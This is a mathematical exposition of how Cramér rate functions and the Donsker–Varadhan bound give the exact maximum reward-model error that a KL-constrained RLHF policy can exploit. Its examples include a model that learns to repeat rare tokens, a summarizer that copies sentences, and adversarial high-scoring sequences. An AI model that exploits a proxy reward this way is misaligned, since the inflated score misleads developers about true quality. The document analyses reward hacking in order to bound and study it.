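# Cramér and Chernoff rate functions as the exact tradeoff between KL budget and exploitable error

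## What are proxy error, a reference policy and a KL budget?

In probability theory, a rate function describes how fast the chance of an unusual average shrinks as the number of observations grows. The mathematician Harald Cramér found the first such function in the 1930s. When developers train a machine learning system to score well on an imperfect measure, part of the gain in score can come from the measure's mistakes. The same rate function gives the largest possible gain from those mistakes when training is allowed to move the system only a certain distance from where it started.

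### A learned reward and its error

The main setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which responses are better, and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses get high numbers. In an early version of this method, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations of a passage and asked for the best one. They fitted a reward model to the choices and trained a 774-million-parameter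 version of GPT-2 to get high numbers from it. About 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style.

A language model in this role goes by the name of a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The number from the reward model is the *proxy reward*, because it stands in for something else: how good the response really is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the relation as a sum,

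$$U = V + X,$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward, $V$ the true reward and $X$ the *proxy error*. Every output has its own $X$. If a response deserves a 3 and the reward model gives it a 5, then $X$ is 2 for that response; where the reward model underrates a response, $X$ is negative.

Some of these errors arise by accident when the reward model is fitted. Lambert mentions policies that learn to repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because an artifact of reward-model training raises the score. Other errors come from the human judgments. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles, it copied whole sentences 98% of the time. The judges had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and they preferred the copied summaries to human-written reference summaries for 84% of the articles. The reward model may have predicted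 the judges' preferences quite well. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the problem to the gap between the quality they wanted and the quality the judges checked. The size of $X$ therefore depends on the choice of $V$, and the error is meaningful only if $V$ is what one actually cares about.

In practice nobody observes $V$, so researchers who want to study the error use a stand-in for it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained much smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. For each response, $X$ is then the difference between the large model's score and a small model's score.

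One convention makes everything later simpler. Suppose a reward model overrates every response by exactly 2. No policy can profit from that, since every response gets the same bonus. Only differences in error between outputs matter, and so it costs nothing to shift $X$ until its mean is zero under the model as it stood before optimization. Call that earlier model $P$ and the optimized one $Q$. The rise in score then splits into two pieces:

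$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\mathbb{E}_P[U] \;=\; \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[V]-\mathbb{E}_P[V]\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

The left side is the rise in score measured during training. The first term on the right is real improvement, and the second, the mean of $X$ under the optimized policy, is the *exploited error*. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the rise is exploited error.

### Distance from the reference policy

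$P$ is the *reference policy*, the distribution over outputs before optimization. We measure how far the optimized policy has moved from it. In RLHF, $P$ is usually the instruction-following model from the first step, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Staying near $P$ makes sense because a reward model learns from a limited range of text. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range where their reward model was valid, and they expected even a simple sentiment reward to lead to incoherent prose without a constraint.

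The standard measure of how far $Q$ has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs $y$ drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of the factor by which optimization changed the probability of $y$. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. An output whose log-ratio is 1 nat has become $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely as before. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ can produce an output that $P$ cannot. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the value, so the divergence isn't a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance".

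A small case shows what a nat buys. Suppose that under the reference policy a certain output has probability 1%, and that training raises it to 50% while shrinking all other outputs in proportion, so that together they fall from 99% to 50%. Because the others all shrink by the same factor, one can treat them as a single lump, and the sum has two terms:

$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.50}{0.01}+0.5\,\log\frac{0.50}{0.99}\;\approx\;1.956-0.342\;=\;1.614\ \text{nats}.$$

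Raising an output's probability from 1% to 50% therefore requires about 1.61 nats. This is the minimum, because shrinking the other outputs' probabilities unevenly would increase the divergence. Producing that output every time would require $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats. If we swap the two policies, the divergence in the 50% case is only 0.64 nats, so we have to state its direction.

The KL divergence needed to make an output more likely depends heavily on how rare the output was under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that score highly under the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, their reference policy. A policy that emits this sequence just 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference. The sequence scored only about 1.9 points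 above the average, so this policy raises the mean score by only about 0.02. Whether an error is worth exploiting therefore depends on both its size and its probability under the reference policy.

### Budgets and prices

There are two ways to write "get a high reward without moving too far". The constrained form sets a limit $K$, the *KL budget*, in nats:

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[U]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le K.$$

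The penalized form has no limit and charges for every nat instead:

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The *KL penalty coefficient* $\beta$ is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. (*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient.) With many prompts, the divergence in both formulas is an average over prompts. Training doesn't change the distribution of prompts, so this average equals the divergence between the two joint distributions of prompt and response, and we can treat a prompt and its response as a single output.

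Mroueh gives the solutions to both problems. Each is the reference policy with every output reweighted by an exponential of its reward. In the constrained problem, the strength of the reweighting is set so that the KL divergence equals the budget. Each budget therefore corresponds to a penalty coefficient, and the choice between a budget and a penalty is largely a matter of convenience, at least for a perfect optimizer.

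Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. They therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training, which made the penalty work much like a budget. At each step, the training code raised $\beta$ if the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it if the divergence was below, by at most 2%. The targets were 6 nats for the descriptive style and 10 nats for the cheerful one, over continuations of 24 tokens.

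Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use KL to keep the policy close to a reference, and he calls the amount of KL available to a run its "KL budget". But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent recipes that omit the KL penalty. The theory still applies to those models, because a finished policy has some divergence from its reference whether or not training penalized it, and the limit on exploited error depends only on that divergence.

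### Describing the error: the function Λ

KL divergence measures how far a policy moves from the reference policy. We also need to describe the error, in particular how often large positive values of $X$ occur under the reference policy. The variance alone isn't enough, because two errors can have the same variance even if one is never much above its average and the other is usually tiny but very occasionally enormous.

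The *moment generating function* keeps track of all of this. It is the mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ under $P$, as a function of a number $\lambda$:

$$M(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]=1+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[X]+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P[X^2]+\cdots$$

The name comes from the expansion on the right, whose coefficients contain the moments of $X$ (its mean, its mean square and so on). A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates large errors. At $\lambda=1$, an output with $X=5$ carries 148 times the weight of an output with $X=0$. Its logarithm is the *cumulant generating function*,

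$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda X}\big].$$

At $\lambda=0$ it equals $\log 1=0$. Differentiating once gives

$$\Lambda'(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[Xe^{\lambda X}]}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda X}]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Lambda'(0)=\mathbb{E}_P[X],$$

which is the mean, and which the shift made earlier has set to zero. Differentiating again,

$$\Lambda''(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[X^2e^{\lambda X}]}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda X}]}-\Lambda'(\lambda)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Lambda''(0)=\mathbb{E}_P[X^2]-\mathbb{E}_P[X]^2,$$

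which is the variance $\sigma^2$. So the graph of $\Lambda$ leaves the origin flat and curves upward, looking at first like the parabola $\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$. Farther out, the rarer and larger errors take over its shape. It never bends downward, because at any $\lambda$ the second derivative is again a variance, that of $X$ after reweighting the outputs by $e^{\lambda X}$.

All this assumes that $\Lambda$ is finite around zero. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, and *light-tailed* if the mean is finite for some positive $\lambda$.

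### The largest gap between a line and a curve

The last ingredient is an operation on curves, the *Legendre transform*. Picture the graph of $\Lambda$, with $\lambda$ running to the right. From the origin draw a straight line of slope $a$, where $a$ is some positive level of error. The curve sets off flat, so the line starts out above it. The curve steepens as it goes, and typically at some point it climbs as fast as the line, then faster, and finally crosses it. Somewhere before the crossing the vertical gap between line and curve was at its largest. The size of that largest gap is the *rate function* at $a$:

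$$I(a)=\sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\{\lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda)\}.$$

("Sup", for supremum, means the largest value, or the value approached if there is no largest.) For a smooth curve, the gap is widest where the line and the curve have the same slope, $\Lambda'(\lambda)=a$. $I$ is zero at $a=0$ and never decreases as $a$ grows, because a steeper line leaves at least as large a gap.

It helps to run this on the earlier example. Let the 1% output have error 9.9 and let every other output have error −0.1. The mean under the reference policy is then $0.01\times 9.9-0.99\times 0.1=0$, as it should be. After training raises the first output to 50%, the mean error is $0.5\times 9.9-0.5\times 0.1=4.9$. Now forget about policies and draw the picture. The curve is

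$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\log\!\big(0.01\,e^{9.9\lambda}+0.99\,e^{-0.1\lambda}\big),$$

and the line has slope 4.9. The gap is widest at $\lambda=(\log 99)/10\approx 0.46$, where the line stands at 2.25 and the curve at 0.64. The difference is 1.61, the same number of nats that the direct calculation gave for moving the output from 1% to 50%.

### The question and its answer

That agreement is an instance of a general fact that determines the largest mean error any policy can reach within a budget of $K$ nats, given a reference policy and a proxy error $X$.

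"Any policy" means every distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le K$, including ones that no training method would find and ones that optimize $X$ directly, even though no developer can observe $X$. The maximum over these policies is therefore an upper bound on exploited error rather than a forecast for a particular model. Because $U$ includes true reward as well as error, a policy that maximizes $U$ may have much less error than the bound allows.

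The largest exploitable error within a budget of $K$ nats is the largest $a$ for which $I(a)\le K$. As a function of $K$, this maximum is the *exploitable-error curve* $a(K)$, which inverts the rate function by mapping nats to error. In the example, a budget of 1.614 nats permits a mean error of at most 4.9.

The upper bound is a familiar kind of inequality. For example, a lemma in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) bounds how far the mean of a random quantity can rise when one conditions on an event, using this same inverse function evaluated at a KL divergence. The answer above makes the stronger claim that the upper bound is exact. Proving this requires constructing policies that reach it, because an upper bound alone could be well above what any policy achieves.

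## How does optimizing the Donsker–Varadhan bound give an exact tradeoff?

One equation supplies both the upper bound on exploited error and the policies that reach it. It involves the *tilted policy* $P_\lambda$, which is the reference policy with each output reweighted by an exponential of its error:

$$P_\lambda(y)=\frac{P(y)\,e^{\lambda X(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda X}]}=P(y)\,e^{\lambda X(y)-\Lambda(\lambda)}.$$

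Dividing by the mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. We call $\lambda$ the *tilt parameter*. At $\lambda=0$ the tilted policy is $P$, and increasing $\lambda$ shifts probability toward outputs with larger errors. In the earlier example, one output has probability 1% and error 9.9, and every other output has error −0.1. Tilting with $\lambda=(\log 99)/10\approx 0.46$ raises the first output's probability to 50%.

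### The KL identity

Let $Q$ be any policy with a finite divergence from $P$ and a finite mean error, and let $\lambda$ be any number for which $\Lambda(\lambda)$ is finite. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\Lambda(\lambda).$$

The proof takes two lines. For each output $y$,

$$\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}=\log\frac{Q(y)}{P_\lambda(y)}+\log\frac{P_\lambda(y)}{P(y)}=\log\frac{Q(y)}{P_\lambda(y)}+\lambda X(y)-\Lambda(\lambda),$$

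and averaging over outputs drawn from $Q$ gives the identity.

$Q$ doesn't have to be a tilted policy here, or to be the result of any optimization. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, starts from a slightly more general equation that compares two tilted policies, and the one above is the case where one of the two has $\lambda=0$. He then derives a whole group of optimization results from it. The only other fact he needs is that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. That fact is itself a short consequence of the inequality $\log t\le t-1$:

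$$-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{R(y)}{Q(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y Q(y)\Big(\frac{R(y)}{Q(y)}-1\Big)\;\le\;0.$$

So the argument below needs no Lagrange multipliers, and calculus comes in only to find the right $\lambda$.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Since $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)$ is at least zero, deleting it from the identity leaves an inequality. For a policy within the budget, so that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le K$, and for any positive $\lambda$, the inequality rearranges to

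$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]\;\le\;\frac{K+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

This is the *Donsker–Varadhan bound*. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits the formula behind it to a 1975 paper by the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. Textbooks usually write it as an equation for $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\sup_Q\big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}.$$

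The two sides are equal because choosing $Q=P_\lambda$ makes the deleted term zero. With any other $Q$, the right side is smaller by the divergence of $Q$ from $P_\lambda$, as *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) points out. Dymetman notes that the same decomposition is called the "evidence lower bound" in machine learning and the variational free energy principle in physics.

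Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are loose, and the tightest comes from an intermediate $\lambda$. In the example, with a budget of 1.614 nats, $\lambda=0.2$ limits the mean error to 8.28, $\lambda=0.46$ to 4.9, and $\lambda=1$ to 6.91. When $\lambda$ is small, dividing the budget by it makes the bound large. When $\lambda$ is large, the rare output with error 9.9 dominates $\Lambda(\lambda)$, and the bound rises toward 9.9, which is useless because every policy satisfies it.

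### Holding the error fixed, or the budget

Suppose we know that a policy has mean error $a$ and want to know how far it must be from the reference. The inequality reads $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\ge\lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda)$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$. Taking the largest right-hand side gives *Kullback's inequality*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\ge\;\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda)\}=I(a).$$

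If we know the budget instead, we take the smallest of the Donsker–Varadhan bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{K+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

The right side is a formula for the exploitable-error curve $a(K)$, the largest $a$ with $I(a)\le K$. To see that the formula and the definition agree, take any $a\ge0$ and follow the equivalences

$$a\le\frac{K+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}\ \text{ for all }\lambda>0\iff \lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda)\le K\ \text{ for all }\lambda>0\iff I(a)\le K.$$

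Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives the left equivalence. The right one follows from the definition of a supremum, since $\lambda=0$ contributes only zero, which never exceeds $K$. The errors with $I(a)\le K$ are therefore exactly those from zero up to the infimum, so the infimum is the inverse of the rate function at $K$.

*Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) and *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) both quote this inverse formula as a known lemma and use it for a different problem, bounding how much better a learning algorithm does on its training data than on new data. Strictly, the formula gives a generalized inverse, because $I$ can jump to infinity (no policy has a mean error above the largest value of $X$). When it does, the inverse is constant over a range of budgets.

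The formula is easier to work with than the original problem because it minimizes over one number, $\lambda$, instead of maximizing over all probability distributions. A suboptimal $\lambda$ still gives a valid upper bound, but a looser one.

### The policies that reach the bound

So far we only have an upper bound. For the other half of the proof, put $Q=P_\lambda$ into the identity. The divergence of $P_\lambda$ from itself is zero, and the mean of $X$ under $P_\lambda$ is $\Lambda'(\lambda)$, the weighted average that came from differentiating $\Lambda$ once. So

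$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda\,\|\,P)=\lambda\,\Lambda'(\lambda)-\Lambda(\lambda).$$

The derivative of the right side is $\lambda\Lambda''(\lambda)$, which is positive for positive $\lambda$ unless the error is the same for every output. The divergence of the tilted policy thus starts at zero and rises steadily as $\lambda$ increases, and for any budget $K$ below its limiting value there is exactly one $\lambda$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda\,\|\,P)=K$. Use that $\lambda$ and solve for the mean error:

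$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[X]=\frac{K+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

The right side is one of the Donsker–Varadhan bounds, which no policy within the budget can exceed. The tilted policy attains this bound, so its mean error is the largest possible and equals $a(K)$, and no other $\lambda$ gives a tighter bound.

The identity also gives the distance by which every other policy misses. If $Q$ is within the budget, subtracting its mean error from $a(K)$ leaves

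$$a(K)-\mathbb{E}_Q[X]=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)}{\lambda}+\frac{K-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\lambda}.$$

The last fraction accounts for any unused budget. A policy that uses the whole budget falls short of the limit by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)/\lambda$, so only the tilted policy reaches it.

Two policies equally far from the reference can have very different amounts of exploited error. As an extreme case, suppose a different output also has probability 1% under the reference policy, with the usual error of −0.1, and that training raises this harmless output to 50% and shrinks everything else in proportion. The divergence is again 1.614 nats, but the output with error 9.9 shrinks to about 0.5% and the mean error is −0.05. The shortfall is 4.95. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)$ directly gives 2.274 nats, and dividing by 0.4595 gives 4.95 again.

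Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding facts for language models that maximize a reward under a KL constraint. They show that the optimum is a unique tilted policy, and that any policy within the budget whose mean reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has a divergence of at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ from that tilted policy. In the example, with error in place of reward, a policy whose mean error is within 0.1 of the limit must be within 0.046 nats of the tilted policy. Any method that nearly reaches the limit must therefore produce nearly the same distribution, whatever algorithm it uses.

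We can also fix the mean error and ask how much divergence a policy wastes. If $Q$ has the same mean error as $P_\lambda$, the identity for $Q$ and the identity for $P_\lambda$ differ only in one term, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)+\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda\,\|\,P).$$

Dymetman calls this a Pythagorean theorem because divergences add here as squared lengths do in a right triangle. Suppose a policy puts 50% on the output with error 9.9 and spreads the other 50% over only half of the remaining outputs. Its mean error is still 4.9, but its divergence from the reference policy is 1.961 nats. The extra 0.347 nats are $0.5\log 2$, its divergence from the tilted policy, and they don't raise the mean error.

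### Goal-oriented divergence and other forms of the problem

Researchers in engineering and finance worked out this result before anyone applied it to reward models. They wanted to know how wrong an average can be when the model used to compute it is wrong.

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) starts from a bank's best guess at the distribution of market conditions and considers the worst expected loss over the set of all distributions within a chosen divergence of that guess. With KL as the divergence and losses as $X$, this is the constrained problem. The paper also treats the penalized form. It mentions the objection that no distribution in such a set can give positive probability to an event that the baseline rules out. That may be a serious defect for a risk manager, but it matters less for a language model, which normally gives some probability to almost any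 string of tokens.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015), in *Path-Space Information Bounds for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Dynamics*, have a simplified scientific model $P$, an unknown true model $Q$, and some quantity $f$ whose average they want. They define

$$\Xi(Q\,\|\,P;f)=\inf_{c>0}\frac{\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{c(f-\mathbb{E}_P[f])}\big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{c}$$

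and call it a *goal-oriented divergence*. This is the curve $a(K)$ for the centred quantity $f-\mathbb{E}_P[f]$, evaluated at the actual divergence of $Q$ from $P$. It deserves the name "divergence" because it is never negative and is zero only if $Q=P$ or $f$ is constant under $P$. It is "goal-oriented" because it depends on the quantity of interest and has the same units. Dupuis and colleagues credit the optimized bounds to earlier work by Chowdhary and Dupuis and by Li and Xie.

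*How biased is your model?* (2017), by Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues, gives the fullest statement. By its Theorem 1, moving from $P$ to $Q$ can raise the mean of $f$ by at most $\Xi(Q\,\|\,P;f)$ and lower it by at most $\Xi(Q\,\|\,P;-f)$. The two limits can differ because the limit on the fall depends on how often $f$ is far *below* its mean. By Theorem 2, the largest change in the mean exactly equals $\Xi$ for budgets up to some threshold, and the tilted distribution whose divergence equals the budget attains it.

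In one example, they fitted a standard lifetime distribution to the failure times of 12 test batteries and asked how far off the probability of failure by a given time could be if the true distribution was within 0.1 nats of the fitted one. Where the fitted probability is 50%, the true probability could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. These limits are the two probabilities of heads for which the KL divergence between a biased coin flip and a fair one is 0.1 nats.

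Gourgoulias and colleagues compare their limits with older inequalities, which they describe as generally loose. The best known, Pinsker's inequality, uses only the divergence and the range of $X$. For the output with error 9.9 and a budget of 1.614 nats, it limits the mean error to 8.98, while the true maximum is 4.9. The exact limit is harder to compute because it requires $\Lambda$. Estimating the mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ from samples requires enough of the rare outputs that contribute most to it, and this quickly gets harder as $\lambda$ grows. They therefore replace $\Lambda$ with a larger function that is easier to obtain, such as one that depends only on the range and mean of $f$. The resulting limit is still valid but can be higher than any policy within the budget reaches for the particular error.

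Reward models differ from these applications because training a policy on a reward that includes the error $X$ pushes the policy toward outputs with large errors. How strongly it does so depends on how much of the reward is error. Nothing pushes a battery's true lifetime distribution toward the worst case, so the bound there is a precaution.

### The KL penalty as a marginal price

For a fixed $\lambda$, the bound $(K+\Lambda(\lambda))/\lambda$ is a straight line in $K$ with slope $1/\lambda$. The value $a(K)$ is the minimum of these lines at budget $K$. A minimum of straight lines is concave, so each further nat of budget permits less additional error than the one before.

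To get the slope, let $\lambda$ increase slightly. The mean error of the tilted policy is $\Lambda'(\lambda)$ and its divergence is $\lambda\Lambda'(\lambda)-\Lambda(\lambda)$, so

$$\frac{da}{dK}=\frac{\Lambda''(\lambda)}{\lambda\,\Lambda''(\lambda)}=\frac1\lambda.$$

Compare this with the penalized form of the problem. Multiplying the identity by $\beta$ and setting $\lambda=1/\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\beta\,\Lambda(1/\beta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{1/\beta}).$$

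$Q$ appears on the right only in a term that is never positive, so the maximum is at the tilted policy with $\lambda=1/\beta$. The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is therefore the slope of the exploitable-error curve at the point where the penalized optimizer stops. The optimizer moves away from the reference as long as the next nat of KL adds more than $\beta$ of error. According to Dymetman, researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning found this exponential solution independently, and researchers fine-tuning language models then largely rediscovered it.

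The example gives these values along the curve:

| Probability of the output with error 9.9 | Budget $K$ (nats) | Largest mean error $a(K)$ | Slope $\beta=1/\lambda$ (error per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.9 | 4.17 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 4.9 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 8.9 | 1.47 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 9.8 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 9.9 | 0 |

At 1.61 nats, for instance, a further 0.1 nats would permit about 0.22 more error.

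The curve $a(K)$ starts with infinite slope in other cases too. For small $\lambda$, the divergence is about $\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$ and the mean error is about $\sigma^2\lambda$, so $a(K)\approx\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which has infinite slope at $K=0$. Theorem 1 of Gourgoulias and colleagues includes this approximation. It can be inaccurate even at small $K$ because it depends only on the variance. In the example, it gives 0.53 at 0.14 nats, where the exact value is 0.9.

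In these formulas the policy optimizes $X$ itself. If it optimizes the proxy reward $U$ instead, the same formulas hold with $U$ in place of $X$. Then $\beta$ is the marginal proxy reward per nat, and only part of that reward is error.

### Where the curve goes flat

Suppose that $X$ has a largest value $x_{\max}$ and that outputs with this value have total probability $p>0$ under the reference policy. A policy that produces only these outputs, in the same proportions as $P$ does, has made each of them $1/p$ times as likely. Its divergence is therefore

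$$\log\frac1p=-\log p,$$

and its mean error is $x_{\max}$, which no policy can exceed. For every budget from $-\log p$ upward, $a(K)=x_{\max}$ and the curve is flat. In the example this happens at $\log 100=4.61$ nats.

As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the tilted policy $P_\lambda$ approaches the policy that produces only the outputs with the largest error, and its divergence approaches $-\log p$ from below. For budgets above $-\log p$, the maximizer may not be unique. For example, if two outputs share the largest error, a policy with enough budget can produce both or only one of them with the same mean error.

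The slope falls to zero only very near the ceiling. It is still 0.54 per nat when all but one in a million draws produce the output with error 9.9, so on a plot the curve would seem to meet the ceiling at an angle. Because $\lambda$ grows only with the logarithm of the odds, the slope $1/\lambda$ shrinks slowly while the remaining divergence shrinks fast.

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a cap on response length has finitely many possible outputs. For a given set of prompts, its error therefore has a largest value, and the curve must eventually go flat, though this can take a very large KL budget. If the rare high-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found were the single output with the largest error, the curve would flatten at about 1,340 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trained with KL targets of 6 and 10 nats. If the largest value of $X$ has probability zero, as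 with many continuous distributions, the curve keeps approaching the ceiling without reaching it.

### Conditions on the error

The error has to be light-tailed, because otherwise every Donsker–Varadhan bound is infinite and the theorem doesn't limit exploited error at any positive budget. The mean error of $Q$ also has to exist. *Uncertainty Quantification for Markov Processes via Variational Principles and Functional Inequalities* (Birrell and Rey-Bellet, 2018) states that if $\Lambda$ is finite on both sides of zero, every distribution at a finite divergence from $P$ has a finite mean.

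Attaining the limit also requires a tilted policy whose divergence equals the budget. Gourgoulias and colleagues state that such a policy can fail to exist only for errors with an upper bound, but their proof assumes that $\Lambda'$ grows without limit whenever $\Lambda$ becomes infinite at a finite $\lambda$. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, allow for errors where $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ are both still finite at the largest $\lambda$ before $\Lambda$ becomes infinite. The formula for $a(K)$ is still correct for these errors, but above a certain budget policies can only come arbitrarily close to the value it gives.

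### Policies that a network can't represent

The proof also assumed that $Q$ could be any distribution, including the tilted policy. A neural network can represent only some distributions, and training finds only some of those. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms often optimize surrogate objectives that only approximate the KL-penalized one.

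The upper bound is unaffected because it holds for each policy separately, as does the formula for the shortfall. On the penalized objective, any candidate policy $Q$ falls below the optimum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)/\lambda$ (*How to post-train on a surrogate*, 2026). So when the tilted policy $P_\lambda$ is out of reach, the best available policy on that objective is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)$.

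The loss can be large. Suppose a network can't distinguish the output with error 9.9 from a harmless output that is equally likely under the reference policy, so it always gives the two the same probability. With a KL budget of 1.614 nats, it can raise their combined probability from 2% to about 58%. Half of that probability goes to the harmless output, so the mean error is 2.82 instead of 4.9.

If the available policies don't include mixtures of one another, the largest error within the class may also fail to be concave in the budget. A penalized optimizer skips the budgets where this error lies below its concave hull, since for every $\beta$ a policy at some other budget scores at least as well. Those budgets have no matching penalty coefficient.

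Every language model, however large, faces a restriction of this kind because it can't choose its prompts. Treating a prompt and its response as a single output gives a valid upper bound, but the tilted policy for these pairs would generally change which prompts occur. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and every response to the first has error +1 while every response to the second has error −1. The mean error is zero, and the formula for pairs allows a mean error of 1 at a budget of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A policy that could choose its prompts would reach this by always choosing the first, but a real policy's mean error stays at zero because all responses to the same prompt have the same error.

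We can fix this by applying the identity to each prompt separately and then averaging over prompts. Let $\Lambda_x(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ over the reference policy's responses to prompt $x$. The average of $\Lambda_x(\lambda)$ over prompts replaces $\Lambda(\lambda)$, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. This average is never larger than $\Lambda(\lambda)$, since the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. In the two-prompt example, the average is zero for every $\lambda$, so the limit on exploited error is correctly zero.

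When the budget applies to the average divergence, the optimal policy tilts every prompt with the same $\lambda$, so an additional nat increases the error at the same rate on every prompt. Yang and colleagues instead limit the divergence on each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own $\lambda$. The total error is then at most what the policy could achieve by dividing the same average budget freely among prompts.

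## What does the tradeoff look like for particular error distributions?

The exploitable-error curve for a particular error can be calculated from its cumulant generating function Λ. Solving $\Lambda'(\lambda)=a$ gives the tilt λ, and substituting that λ into $\lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda)$ gives the rate function $I(a)$. The exploitable error at KL budget $K$ is the $a$ at which $I(a)=K$. For some distributions each step has a short formula. The curves differ widely, even between errors with the same variance.

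### Gaussian error

Suppose that under the reference policy $X$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2}{2},\qquad \Lambda'(\lambda)=\lambda .$$

The tilt for a mean error of $a$ is therefore $\lambda=a$, and

$$I(a)=a^2-\frac{a^2}{2}=\frac{a^2}{2},\qquad a(K)=\sqrt{2K}.$$

A budget of 0.5 nats permits a mean error of 1, a budget of 2 nats permits 2, and a budget of 8 nats permits 4. Doubling the error takes four times the budget. If the standard deviation is σ instead of 1, the curve is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For Gaussian error, this formula, used earlier as an approximation for small budgets, is exact at every budget.

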